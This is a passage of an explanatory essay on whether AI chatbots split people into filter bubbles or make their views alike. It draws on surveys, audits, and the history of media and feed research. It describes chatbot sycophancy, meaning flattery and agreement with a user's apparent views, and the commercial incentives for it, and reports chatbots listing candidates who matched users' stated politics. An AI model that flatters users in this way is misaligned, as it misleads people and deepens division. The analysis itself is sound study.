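# Whether AI splits people into filter bubbles or draws them toward one view

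## What the two worries claim, and how they can be told apart

People increasingly ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about politics, science and AI news, which raises two opposite worries. One is that chatbots will tailor their answers to each user until people no longer share a common set of facts. This is fragmentation, in which the beliefs of different people or groups, including their beliefs about facts, grow further apart. The other is that millions of people will ask a few similar systems their questions and come to think alike. This is homogenization, in which the range of beliefs across a whole population shrinks, whether or not the shared beliefs are true.

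Suppose a Democrat and a Republican ask the same chatbot the same question: how have the tariffs affected the country? If the worry about fragmentation is right, the Democrat gets an answer that leads with higher prices, and the Republican gets one that leads with factory jobs. Both answers may be accurate. A year later, each voter is more certain, and they disagree about what happened to prices as well as whether the tariffs were worth it. If the worry about homogenization is right, both voters get nearly the same answer, with the same points in the same order, and their opinions drift toward it. If the answer contains a mistake, both voters now believe it, and neither can correct the other.

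Each prediction has two steps, one about what people read and one about what they later believe, and the first can happen without the second. A voter who distrusts the chatbot may read the same answer as her neighbour and shift her view in the opposite direction. An audit of the chatbot's answers is therefore not enough to show whether either prediction is right.

In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults, 54% said political division comes mainly from different beliefs about how to address the country's problems, while 43% said it comes mainly from reliance on different facts.

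### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers first train on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Rival developers use much of the same writing, which is one reason their products resemble one another. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) add that prediction itself narrows the output, because a system that favours likely continuations will favour common phrasings and views over rare ones. They also argue that the output does not settle on a neutral midpoint, because English-speaking and affluent populations supply so much of the text. Their paper is a review, and much of its evidence concerns style (college essays, Reddit posts), so it supports the claim that chatbots write alike better than the claim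 that they make people vote or reason alike.

Preference training comes next. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers build a "reward model" that predicts which answer the raters would prefer, then tune the chatbot to score well on it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this procedure serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like directness and 40% like careful caveats, the tuned model will be direct with everyone. A few thousand raters can therefore determine how a system addresses billions of people.

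Then the company releases the result, with one default behaviour, to all its customers. Everyone who types the same short question with no background gets that default.

Several things have the opposite effect, most obviously the wording of the question. For *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters at NPR, the US public radio network, posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. When the reporters added that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the stated politics.

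That result also depends on the conversation so far, since the model computes each reply from the whole exchange. A preference the user mentions in passing at the start is still part of the input ten questions later.

Stored memory extends the same effect across conversations. ChatGPT can summarize a user's earlier chats and draw on them in new ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, the model can often still see the user's full name, rough location and some usage data, as Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes in its write-up of an audit of 160 people's ChatGPT accounts.

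A chatbot's answers also depend on standing instructions from its maker, which the company places ahead of whatever the user types. These instructions differ between companies and change without notice. According to NPR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published policies before the 2026 midterms on how their chatbots should handle election questions, while Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, published none. People who choose different chatbots therefore get different instructions, as well as different training and web sources.

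Finally there is chance. ChatGPT does not give exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between two people's answers proves nothing until one knows how much two answers to the same person differ. Princeton CITP handled this by sending every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. (The preliminary result was a small tilt toward the user's own party.)

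### Personalization and sycophancy

Personalization means changing an answer according to what the system knows or infers about the user. Chatbots do this, as do the older systems behind what Eli Pariser called the filter bubble, in which a person sees mostly what fits their existing views. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users, or to agree with or favour the views they seem to hold.

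People often treat personalization and sycophancy as one thing. They overlap, but either can occur without the other in any sense that matters for public opinion. A chatbot that gives an Ohioan the Ohio registration deadline, or gives a beginner a simpler explanation of tariffs than it gives an economist, is personalizing without flattering anybody. Gârbacea defends personalization largely on such grounds, while listing filter bubbles among its dangers. A chatbot with no memory and no profile can still be sycophantic if a question reveals the answer the user hopes for, such as "Isn't it obvious that the tariffs failed?"

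Personalization and sycophancy also arise differently. Developers have to build personalization, either by giving the model a user's past conversations or by training a component for each user, whereas sycophancy can be part of the default behaviour that everyone receives. A model that tends to please whoever is asking gives opposite answers to people with opposite views. People using the same model may therefore still get different answers, and switching off memory would not remove the whole risk of fragmentation.

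A real conversation can mix the two in ways that are hard to separate. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. Johnson chose these criteria and asked for candidates to be matched to them. But Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that in doing this the system may select material that reinforces the user's existing leaning, so that he ends up more confident without having learned much.

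### Four quantities

Arguments about the two worries tend to run together four things that a researcher would measure separately.

The spread of opinion is how widely beliefs vary across the population. The distance between groups is the gap between their average members, such as the average Democrat and the average Republican. Political scientists call a growing gap in positions ideological polarization. Affective polarization is dislike between the groups, which can rise even when their positions don't change. The correlation of errors is how much people's mistakes coincide. A correlated error is one that many people or models make because they rely on the same source or training. Accuracy is how close beliefs are to the truth, and the accuracy of the average belief is different from the accuracy of the average person.

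A small example shows how these can change independently. Princeton CITP rated the slant of answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The example uses the same scale for beliefs about the tariffs, from −3 (great harm) to +3 (great benefit), and assumes, only for the arithmetic, that the truth is 0. Three Democrats and three Republicans start out disagreeing, both within and between parties. In the first scenario, all six read the same answer, rated +2, and each moves halfway toward it. (An answer at −2 would give the mirror image.) In the second, the chatbot gives every Democrat the same answer at −2 and every Republican the same answer at +2, and everyone adopts the answer they receive.

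| | Start | One shared answer | One answer per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' beliefs | −3, −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −2, −2, −2 |
| Republicans' beliefs | −1, 1, 3 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.91 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| Gap between party averages | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Direction of errors | 3 low, 3 high | 1 low, 5 high | all Democrats low, all Republicans high |
| Error of the average belief | 0 | 1 | 0 |
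| Average person's error | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

With one shared answer, the spread and the gap both halve, so the group is less polarized by both measures. But the average belief, which was exactly right at the start because the errors on either side cancelled out, is now one point off because five of the six people err in the same direction.

Oddly, the average person has become more accurate, because the people at the extremes have moved toward the middle. The average squared error of individuals equals the variance of their beliefs (the square of the standard deviation) plus the squared error of the average belief. This total is 3.67 + 0 = 3.67 at the start and 0.92 + 1 = 1.92 after one reading, so the fall in variance outweighs the new shared error.

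The gain does not last if people keep asking. When all six repeatedly move halfway toward +2, the average person's error rises to 1.5 on the second round and 1.75 on the third, which is worse than at the start. It approaches 2 as everyone converges on the same wrong belief. An experiment that stopped after one conversation would have recorded an improvement.

With one answer per party, disagreement inside each party disappears while the gap between the parties doubles. The range of beliefs in the whole population shrinks from six points to four, so this is homogenization by the definition above, but it is also fragmentation. The two most convenient statistics don't reveal this, because the standard deviation barely changes and the average belief is still perfectly accurate. This could happen without any profile of the individual user if each party's supporters settled on a chatbot of their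 own, with its own uniform default.

So a finding that "AI reduces polarization" or "AI reduces diversity" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities the researchers measured, and over how many rounds.

### How many people ask

Neither worry matters much if few people ask chatbots political questions. For 2026, estimates of the share of US adults who use chatbots for election information range from 8% to 40%.

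The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 US adults. About half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using them to find out about the elections. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of all those using chatbots for election information, 76% wanted to know where candidates stand, and 40%, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

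The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, and researchers at the Carter Center. It is the share of people who had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28%, as the Arabic-language news site Lebanon24 reported in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. A quarter of Americans had asked AI about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks earlier.

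Much of the gap between 8% and 40% probably comes from what counts as use. Someone who once checked a registration deadline with a chatbot has used it for an election task, but may well tell a pollster that she is not "using" chatbots for the election. Questions that list possible purposes also count more people as users. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey that listed fact-checking and winning arguments among the possible reasons, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% sometimes do.

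The answer scale matters just as much. When Pew Research Center asked in August 2025 how often people get news from chatbots, 9% answered "often" or "sometimes"; including those who answered "rarely" raises the figure to 25%. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a plainer question about what people use chatbots for, and 13% said news. A question about intention can also give a lower number than the broad counts. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May poll of registered voters in which 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

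Timing adds to the confusion because interest rises as an election approaches, but an eleven-point jump in two weeks is also a reason to be a little wary of the method. Asking the same question over time is a better guide to the trend. AP-NORC asked in the summers of 2024 and 2026 how often people get information about the government from chatbots, and the share answering "never" fell from 69% to 51%. In 2026, 11% got such information daily and another 11% at least weekly. Only 7% had much trust in it.

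All these figures leave out people who see AI answers without looking for them. Princeton CITP cites a figure that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search engines, and in the poll that caucusai described, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. A search summary usually responds to a few typed words, without a long conversation in which the user has described their politics, so there is less information that could lead to a sycophantic answer. The most common way people see AI-written political information may therefore be closer to the single shared answer than to the tailored one, while the smaller group who discuss their ballots with a chatbot are more exposed to tailoring.

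## Earlier fears: mass media, then online filter bubbles

Both worries are older than chatbots. From the 1830s to the 1970s, critics of newspapers, radio and television mostly feared that a few large sources would give everyone the same opinions. Once cable television and the internet had multiplied the sources, critics began to fear that people would split into filter bubbles. Researchers tested both fears and usually found smaller effects on people's beliefs than the critics had expected.

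### Why critics expected mass media to make people alike

The simplest argument is that people who take in the same material will come to hold the same opinions. Mill (1859), in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*, complained that English people of different ranks and trades had once lived in different worlds but now "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". He also blamed easier travel, commerce, schooling that gave everyone a common stock of facts and sentiments, and the growing power of public opinion over politicians, which left dissenters with no protectors. Mill thought a society needed dissenters to point out its errors, and he expected people to keep changing their views, but all together.

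A generation earlier, Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that only a newspaper can "drop the same thought into a thousand minds at the same moment". He thought a newspaper's influence would grow as citizens became more equal and individually weaker, because it addresses each reader as if in the name of all the others. He mostly approved, because scattered people who shared an opinion had no other way to find one another. He also expected a country with many local governments to have many newspapers. His argument therefore implies that readers of the same newspaper will tend to agree, but that the whole country will do so only where newspapers are few.

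In *The Culture Industry*, Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) blamed concentrated ownership for the sameness of popular culture. The two German philosophers were writing in exile in the United States, where a handful of film studios and radio networks supplied most popular entertainment and depended on the banks and the electrical industry. They argued that such companies produce much the same thing under different labels. They thought the difference between an expensive film and a cheap one, or between a Chrysler and a General Motors car, mainly serves to sort customers into types, so that there is something for everybody and nobody escapes. This is an early argument that a product can suit its customer and still come from a uniform supply. But the essay is cultural criticism and includes no measurements of what audiences came to believe. Adorno and Horkheimer also treat the public's apparent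 contentment as part of the system, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against their argument.

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues tried to measure the effect in *Mainstreaming of America* (1980). They recorded what happened in samples of prime-time and weekend daytime drama on the US networks, then compared the survey answers of heavy and light television viewers. They used "mainstreaming" to mean that heavy viewers from different backgrounds give more similar answers than light viewers from those backgrounds, because years of the same stories outweigh the differences in their own experience. For example, light viewers with low incomes were much more likely than light viewers with high incomes to call fear of crime a serious personal problem. The gap was smaller among heavy viewers because those with high incomes were more afraid than light viewers with high incomes.

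Gerbner and colleagues also proposed "resonance", in which television affects people more when their surroundings resemble what they see on screen. First Look's *Cultivation Theory*, a companion page to a communication textbook, lists mainstreaming and resonance together as processes that make the public homogeneous and fearful. Grouping them this way is a little odd, since resonance should widen the gap between people in dangerous neighbourhoods and people in safe ones. A theory that includes both processes can explain either a narrowing or a widening gap after the fact.

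Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, sociologists at Columbia University, were more concerned with what the media leave out. In *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action* (1948), they reasoned that because businesses pay for American media, programmes rarely raise basic questions about how society is organized, and audiences rarely think to ask them. But they doubted that the media could easily convert anyone. They thought propaganda works only if at least one of three conditions holds: nobody answers it, it redirects an attitude people already have (as an advertisement moves people from one toothpaste to another), or personal contact backs it up. The radio priest Charles Coughlin, for instance, had such contact behind him, because his listeners also met in local groups to discuss his broadcasts.

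Opinion can also seem uniform because people who disagree stay silent. Tocqueville observed that Americans argued freely until the majority had made up its mind, then fell silent. A dissenter kept his life and property, but his political career was over, and people who privately agreed with him kept away for fear of being shunned too. Tocqueville thought European kings had less power over opinion, because someone who offended the king could find protectors among the aristocracy or the people.

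In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann turned this idea into a testable theory, the "spiral of silence". According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, she wanted to explain why expectations about who would win the 1965 West German election swung sharply while the two main parties were level in voting intentions. She proposed that people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing say less, which makes it look smaller and silences more of its supporters. AURA Lab gives the example of a workplace where several employees dislike a new initiative but each takes the others' silence for agreement, so the plan appears to have unanimous support.

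The media matter to this process because they are where people learn what others seem to think. Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* says they have this power because they are everywhere, repeat themselves, and resemble one another. But the theory is mainly about what people are willing to say. If Noelle-Neumann was right, an opinion can vanish from public conversation while many people still hold it, and an anonymous poll would find more disagreement than people express openly.

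### The reply: people talk to each other

The first researchers to study audiences found that mass media had less power than critics had assumed. *Communication, Mass*, an encyclopedia article, describes the Payne Fund studies of the early 1930s, which linked moviegoing to some undesirable behaviour in young people but did not conclude that films had a pervasive influence on them. Later studies of dictatorships suggested that mass persuasion mattered less as a means of control once the dictator had taken power.

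Elections gave a cleaner test of the media's influence. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet interviewed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only about 8% switched from one candidate to the other. The campaign much more often strengthened voters' existing preferences. *Effects of Mass Communication*, a review from the 1950s, gives the reasons researchers had settled on by then: people choose what to listen to, arrive with opinions, and notice what fits those opinions.

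Voters in Erie County also mentioned conversations as an influence more often than radio or newspapers. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld pursued this in *Personal Influence* (1955), for which they interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They described a "two-step flow" in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else. Opinion leaders were ordinary people who followed a subject more closely than their friends did. They were found at every level of society, and the woman others consulted about fashion was usually not the one they consulted about politics.

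The main reply to the fear that mass media would make people think alike was that audiences belong to families, churches and unions. Each group can interpret a broadcast differently or reject it, so the same broadcast need not produce the same belief.

Still, the reply has limits. Todd Gitlin objected in *Media Sociology* (1978) that Lazarsfeld's school looked for changes of mind over a few weeks or months, and so could not detect the media's influence on assumptions that people held the whole time. The opinion leaders might also all be following the same news. There is good evidence that the media affect which issues people consider important, though people who agree on that can still disagree about what to do. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and found that the voters'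 ranking of the main issues matched the emphasis in the news almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation alone cannot rule out that editors were following their readers.

The evidence for Gerbner's and Noelle-Neumann's theories is weaker. When Paul Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's survey data in 1980 and controlled for several viewer characteristics at once, most of the relationship with television disappeared, and people who watched no television were more fearful than light viewers. James Shanahan and Michael Morgan, who defend the theory, put the average correlation between viewing and beliefs that match what television shows at about 0.09 in *Television and Its Viewers* (1999). For the spiral of silence, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.1 between feeling that others agree and being willing to speak. A correlation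 of 0.1 means one variable accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. A small effect could still add up over decades, but these studies don't show that it did.

### Three networks, then cable

US television news came closest to the conditions the critics feared. From the 1950s to the 1980s, three networks, NBC, CBS and ABC, supplied most of it. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews cites Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, which reports that 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s were showing one of the three network newscasts, compared with 75% by the mid-1970s. These figures count only sets that were switched on, so the share of all Americans watching was lower.

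The three newscasts were alike partly because each had only two competitors and did better by staying close to the middle. A channel with dozens of competitors gains viewers by being different. Network reporters also relied heavily on official sources, such as politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for large organizations. As Ponce de Leon argues in a passage Matthews quotes, this gave viewers the impression that everyone important held views within a fairly narrow range.

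CBS enforced the limits of that range on its own staff. In 1961 its head, William Paley, dismissed the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later, to Smith's annoyance, broadcasters could say the same things without trouble. The country's mood had changed, and the networks had then changed what they counted as neutral.

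American opinion on the Vietnam War had shifted before Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor, told his viewers in February 1968 that the war was heading for a stalemate. In August 1965, 24% of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. By October 1967, 47% said so and 44% disagreed. *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), Daniel Hallin's study of television coverage of the war, found that reporters mostly kept to the official view in the early years and became more critical as politicians in Washington began to disagree with one another. Admirers of the network era often cite Vietnam as the case in which a shared source helped a country see its mistake, but Matthews, following the critic Louis Menand, calls moments such as Cronkite's broadcast rare.

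A shared newscast did not always produce shared opinions. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) compared Americans who followed politics closely with those who did not. In 1964, when leaders of both parties backed the Vietnam War, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives both supported it more than inattentive people did. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still backed it, though both groups were watching the same three networks. The newscasts drew viewers together while the officials on screen agreed, and helped divide them once the officials disagreed.

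The historian Stephen Mihm thinks the growth of cable television helped to break up a shared reality, as viewers found channels that matched their politics. In a column in the Times Leader, he recounts that Congress cleared the way for new channels with the Cable Act of 1984, and that the number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998.

Markus Prior found that more media choice could make the electorate more partisan without changing anyone's opinions. In the 1970s, every television channel showed news at half past six, and many people with little interest in politics watched it because nothing else was on. In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), Prior used surveys to compare people who preferred entertainment with people who preferred news, at different levels of access to cable and the internet. With more choice, the entertainment fans watched less news, knew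 less about politics and voted less often, while the news fans learned more and voted more. Because the entertainment fans had also been the less partisan voters, the electorate became more partisan as they voted less.

In Prior's account, cable mainly divided people who follow the news from people who avoid it. In a later review, *Media and Political Polarization* (2013), he found no firm evidence that partisan channels had made ordinary Americans more partisan. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu found such evidence in *Bias in Cable News* (2017). Their method relied on people watching a channel more when it has a low number on the dial, and on cable companies assigning those numbers more or less arbitrarily. Where the channel's position led people to watch Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share of their vote rose by 0.3 percentage points. That is a large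 effect for so little viewing, but it applies to people whose viewing depends on channel numbers, and they may not be typical.

### The fear reverses

The economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson described the new fear before most people were online. Their paper *Could the Internet Balkanize Science?* (1996) starts from the fact that attention is limited. A biologist, for example, might have time to keep up with only ten colleagues. If she can only talk to people in her own building, most of the ten will work in other fields, and she will hear about those fields whether she wants to or not. Online, she can pick ten people anywhere in the world who share her exact specialty. The fields then have less contact with one another, even though each scientist can reach more people.

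The result depends on what people want. A biologist who likes variety can use the same network to find ten colleagues in ten different fields, which in the model makes the whole community more integrated. Better connections therefore strengthen whatever preference people already have, so determining whether they divide or integrate a community requires evidence about those preferences.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, applied the idea to politics in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that a democracy needs citizens to come across views they did not choose and to share some experiences, and that a perfectly customized newspaper would prevent both. He worried about echo chambers, groups whose members hear mostly one another and distrust outside sources. He argued that such groups become more extreme because their members hear mostly arguments for their own side and adjust their views to keep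 one another's approval.

Sunstein later tested this with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They put about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into ten small groups of like-minded people to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and opinions within most groups were more uniform. This resembles the case of one answer per party in the earlier tariff example.

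In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that software now chose what people saw online, though they had not asked it to and could not see what it left out. His best-known example was two friends who searched Google for "BP" in 2010, during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got investment information and the other got news of the spill. But two searches cannot show whether politics, location or chance caused the difference.

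### What the tests of the filter bubble found

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Aniko Hannak and colleagues measured how much Google tailored its results to each user. They ran the same searches at the same time from 200 people's accounts and from fresh accounts with no history, so that they could subtract variation that wasn't due to personalization. On average, about 12% of results differed because of personalization, and much of that came from the user's location. In a 2023 study, Ronald Robertson and colleagues compared what Google showed volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 US elections with what the volunteers clicked. The sources people chose to visit were more partisan than the ones Google showed them.

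Browsing records support the same conclusion. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the share of conservatives among the other visitors to the news sites people used. The share was 60.6% for the average conservative and 53.1% for the average liberal, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The equivalent gap was 1.8 points for broadcast television news, 10.4 for national newspapers, and 39.4 for the people with whom Americans discussed politics. Online news in 2009 therefore separated liberals from conservatives much less than the people they discussed politics with did. But the measure treats all visitors to a site as having read the same thing, so it would miss differences in the articles they saw.

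In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao studied, article by article, three months of browsing by 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Articles that people reached through social media or search came from more partisan sources than those they reached by going straight to a news site, as Pariser would predict. But social media and search also brought people more material from the side they liked less. Both effects were modest, because most reading began at the home page of a familiar news organization.

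Facebook was more divided than the web as a whole. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed the political news seen by 208 million American users around the 2020 election and found large differences between what conservatives and liberals saw, including a set of sources that almost only conservatives used. The differences grew at each stage, from what a user's friends and pages had posted, to what the ranking system showed, to what the user clicked or liked. This is evidence that both the algorithm and the users contributed to the divide.

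To test whether this changes beliefs, academics working with Facebook's owner, Meta, changed the feeds of consenting users for three months in the autumn of 2020. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a list of the latest posts for random samples drawn from about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These users spent less time on the platforms, saw more political content and, on Facebook, saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The researchers detected no change in how far apart the users were on issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics.

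Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble idea more directly in an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36%. Again, they found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

An experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign did find an effect, although it tested a different change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 users a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension reordered feeds as users scrolled, showing some people more of these posts and others fewer. After ten days, those who saw fewer felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about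 two points colder. The researchers compare this with the change that normally takes about three years in the United States.

The Facebook and X results are compatible because Nyhan and colleagues changed which side the posts came from, while Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile the posts were. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can increase dislike between groups without shutting anyone off from opposing views, and that adding more sources from the other side does little to reduce that dislike. This is evidence against a simple version of Pariser's thesis, but it does not show that ranking systems are harmless.

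We can't learn much from these experiments about the effects of ten years of personalized feeds. The Facebook users had spent years on the platform before researchers changed their feeds, so the experiments measured the effect of leaving a bubble, and any earlier damage might have remained. Some evidence for this comes from a 2023 experiment on X, in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, but people who moved in the opposite direction did not become less conservative. This seems to be partly because users of the ranked feed had begun to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

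A second limit is that everyone else's feed stayed the same. Politicians and news organizations still wrote for the ranking system, and the people in the experiment still talked to friends who used it. If everyone's feed changed at once, publishers might change what they produced, and no experiment on individuals can measure that. The comparison itself is also disputed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta's emergency measures around the 2020 election meant the ordinary ranked feed contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment.

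Long-run trends are rougher evidence, but they don't fit the filter-bubble thesis well. Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by the same economists, compares 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. Dislike between parties rose fastest in the United States and fell in several others, though internet use spread in all of them. The internet may still have contributed where other conditions were right, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

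### Where the comparison with chatbots holds and where it fails

AI chatbots most resemble television in how few companies can supply them. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, who argues that high barriers to entry in radio and television gave elites and experts a monopoly, and that AI chatbots probably belong in the same category as those media. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies can do it, and each has the same reason the networks had to avoid offending half its customers. Mihm compares the resulting answers to a digital Walter Cronkite, and Matthews also takes network news as a model for chatbots.

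A commenter on Language Log points out a weakness in this history: American radio was much cheaper to produce than television and ended up serving many small audiences. The cost of programming therefore determined how alike the stations were more than broadcasting technology did. Building a leading chatbot model is expensive, but adapting an existing one for a political movement or a church is fairly cheap. If many people use adapted versions, the market could look more like American radio than like the three television networks, even with only a few underlying models.

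The comparison is weaker in how people receive the answers. Everyone who watched Cronkite knew that millions of others were watching too, and a critic could respond to a broadcast that the whole country had seen. A chatbot's answer is private, so users don't know what anyone else received, and researchers have to collect answers account by account to find out, as Princeton CITP did. Privacy may also weaken the social pressure that Tocqueville and Noelle-Neumann described, because a person can ask a chatbot an unpopular question without colleagues hearing it.

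People also have to ask a chatbot for information. Tocqueville noted that a newspaper comes to its reader without being sought, and Prior found that network news reached uninterested people because nothing else was on. The minority of Americans who ask chatbots about elections presumably already want to know about them, but AI summaries in search results reach people who didn't ask for them, as network news did.

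The largest difference is that a chatbot replies. Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, on which a person can answer back, with the radio, which turned everyone into a listener. A chatbot combines the two. A company can give millions of people a chatbot with the same default behaviour, and each of them can argue with it, ask for sources or tell it to take the other side. A social media feed selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to each message.

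This also changes how the two-step flow applies. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues thought that conversation persuaded people better than radio did because people trust their friends and because a friend can respond to objections. The variety of those friends kept a uniform broadcast from producing uniform opinions. A chatbot can also respond to objections, and can do so for millions of people at once, though few people trust it as much as a friend. If people ask a chatbot about the news when they would once have asked a well-informed neighbour, the same few companies supply both steps of the flow.

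## The case that AI will split people into separate realities

People who expect AI to split users into separate realities think companies have commercial reasons to let chatbots agree with everyone. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), base this prediction on the history of social media. In 2009 Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity, and Twitter and YouTube later did something similar. The companies earned money from advertising, so they wanted people to stay longer. Posts full of moral outrage held people's attention, so ranking systems spread them, and users who got likes for outrage learned to post more of it. In their account, the companies were trying to maximize engagement and polarized Americans without intending to.

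Brady and Finkel of Northwestern University expect chatbots that carry advertising to repeat the pattern. A chatbot has no other users to provoke, so they think it will keep people's attention mainly by flattering them. A user who hears that her political grievances are justified will stay longer, become more certain, and think worse of people who disagree with her. This would push groups further apart and make them dislike each other more.

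Brady and Finkel answer the objection that a chatbot is not a social network by arguing that the business model matters more than the technology, and they point out that broadcast television also sold its audience's attention. But television is an awkward example for them, because the three American networks depended on advertising and still kept their newscasts close to the middle. Advertising rewards a large audience, and it favours division only if a company can give different customers different things, which NBC could not do but a chatbot can. The social media half of the argument is also less settled than Brady and Finkel suggest, since the Facebook experiments of 2020 found no measurable effect on polarization.

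### How much advertising chatbots carry

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October the company reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that it was selling ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service. By then, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

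Google began testing ads in AI Mode, the version of its search engine that writes answers, in the United States in May 2025. In October 2026 it announced ads in ten more countries and, for American users, ads during follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Brady and Finkel write that Google has told advertisers it plans to put ads in its Gemini chatbot in 2026, and that Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target ads on its other services. Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude.

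These ads work differently from the ones in a social media feed, and the difference weakens Brady and Finkel's argument somewhat. Under its *Ad policies* (2026), OpenAI doesn't accept political ads or place ads of any kind in conversations that involve political advocacy or focus on contentious social issues. Most advertisers also pay for clicks or sales, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). An hour of agreeable talk about immigration may therefore earn OpenAI nothing directly, but the company benefits if the user enjoys it, comes back the next day and asks which running shoes to buy.

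OpenAI denies that it pursues even this kind of engagement. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Brady and Finkel think the promise about answers does not address the problem. Even if advertisers never influence an answer, the company's own staff could keep releasing whichever version of a model more people return to. The promise about time spent is more relevant, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

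Advertising is also still a small part of OpenAI's business. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* estimates that ads made up about 2.5% of the company's revenue in August. Most of the money comes from subscriptions and from businesses. The incentive to flatter remains, because a subscriber who feels understood is also more likely to renew.

### How agreement could lead to more agreement

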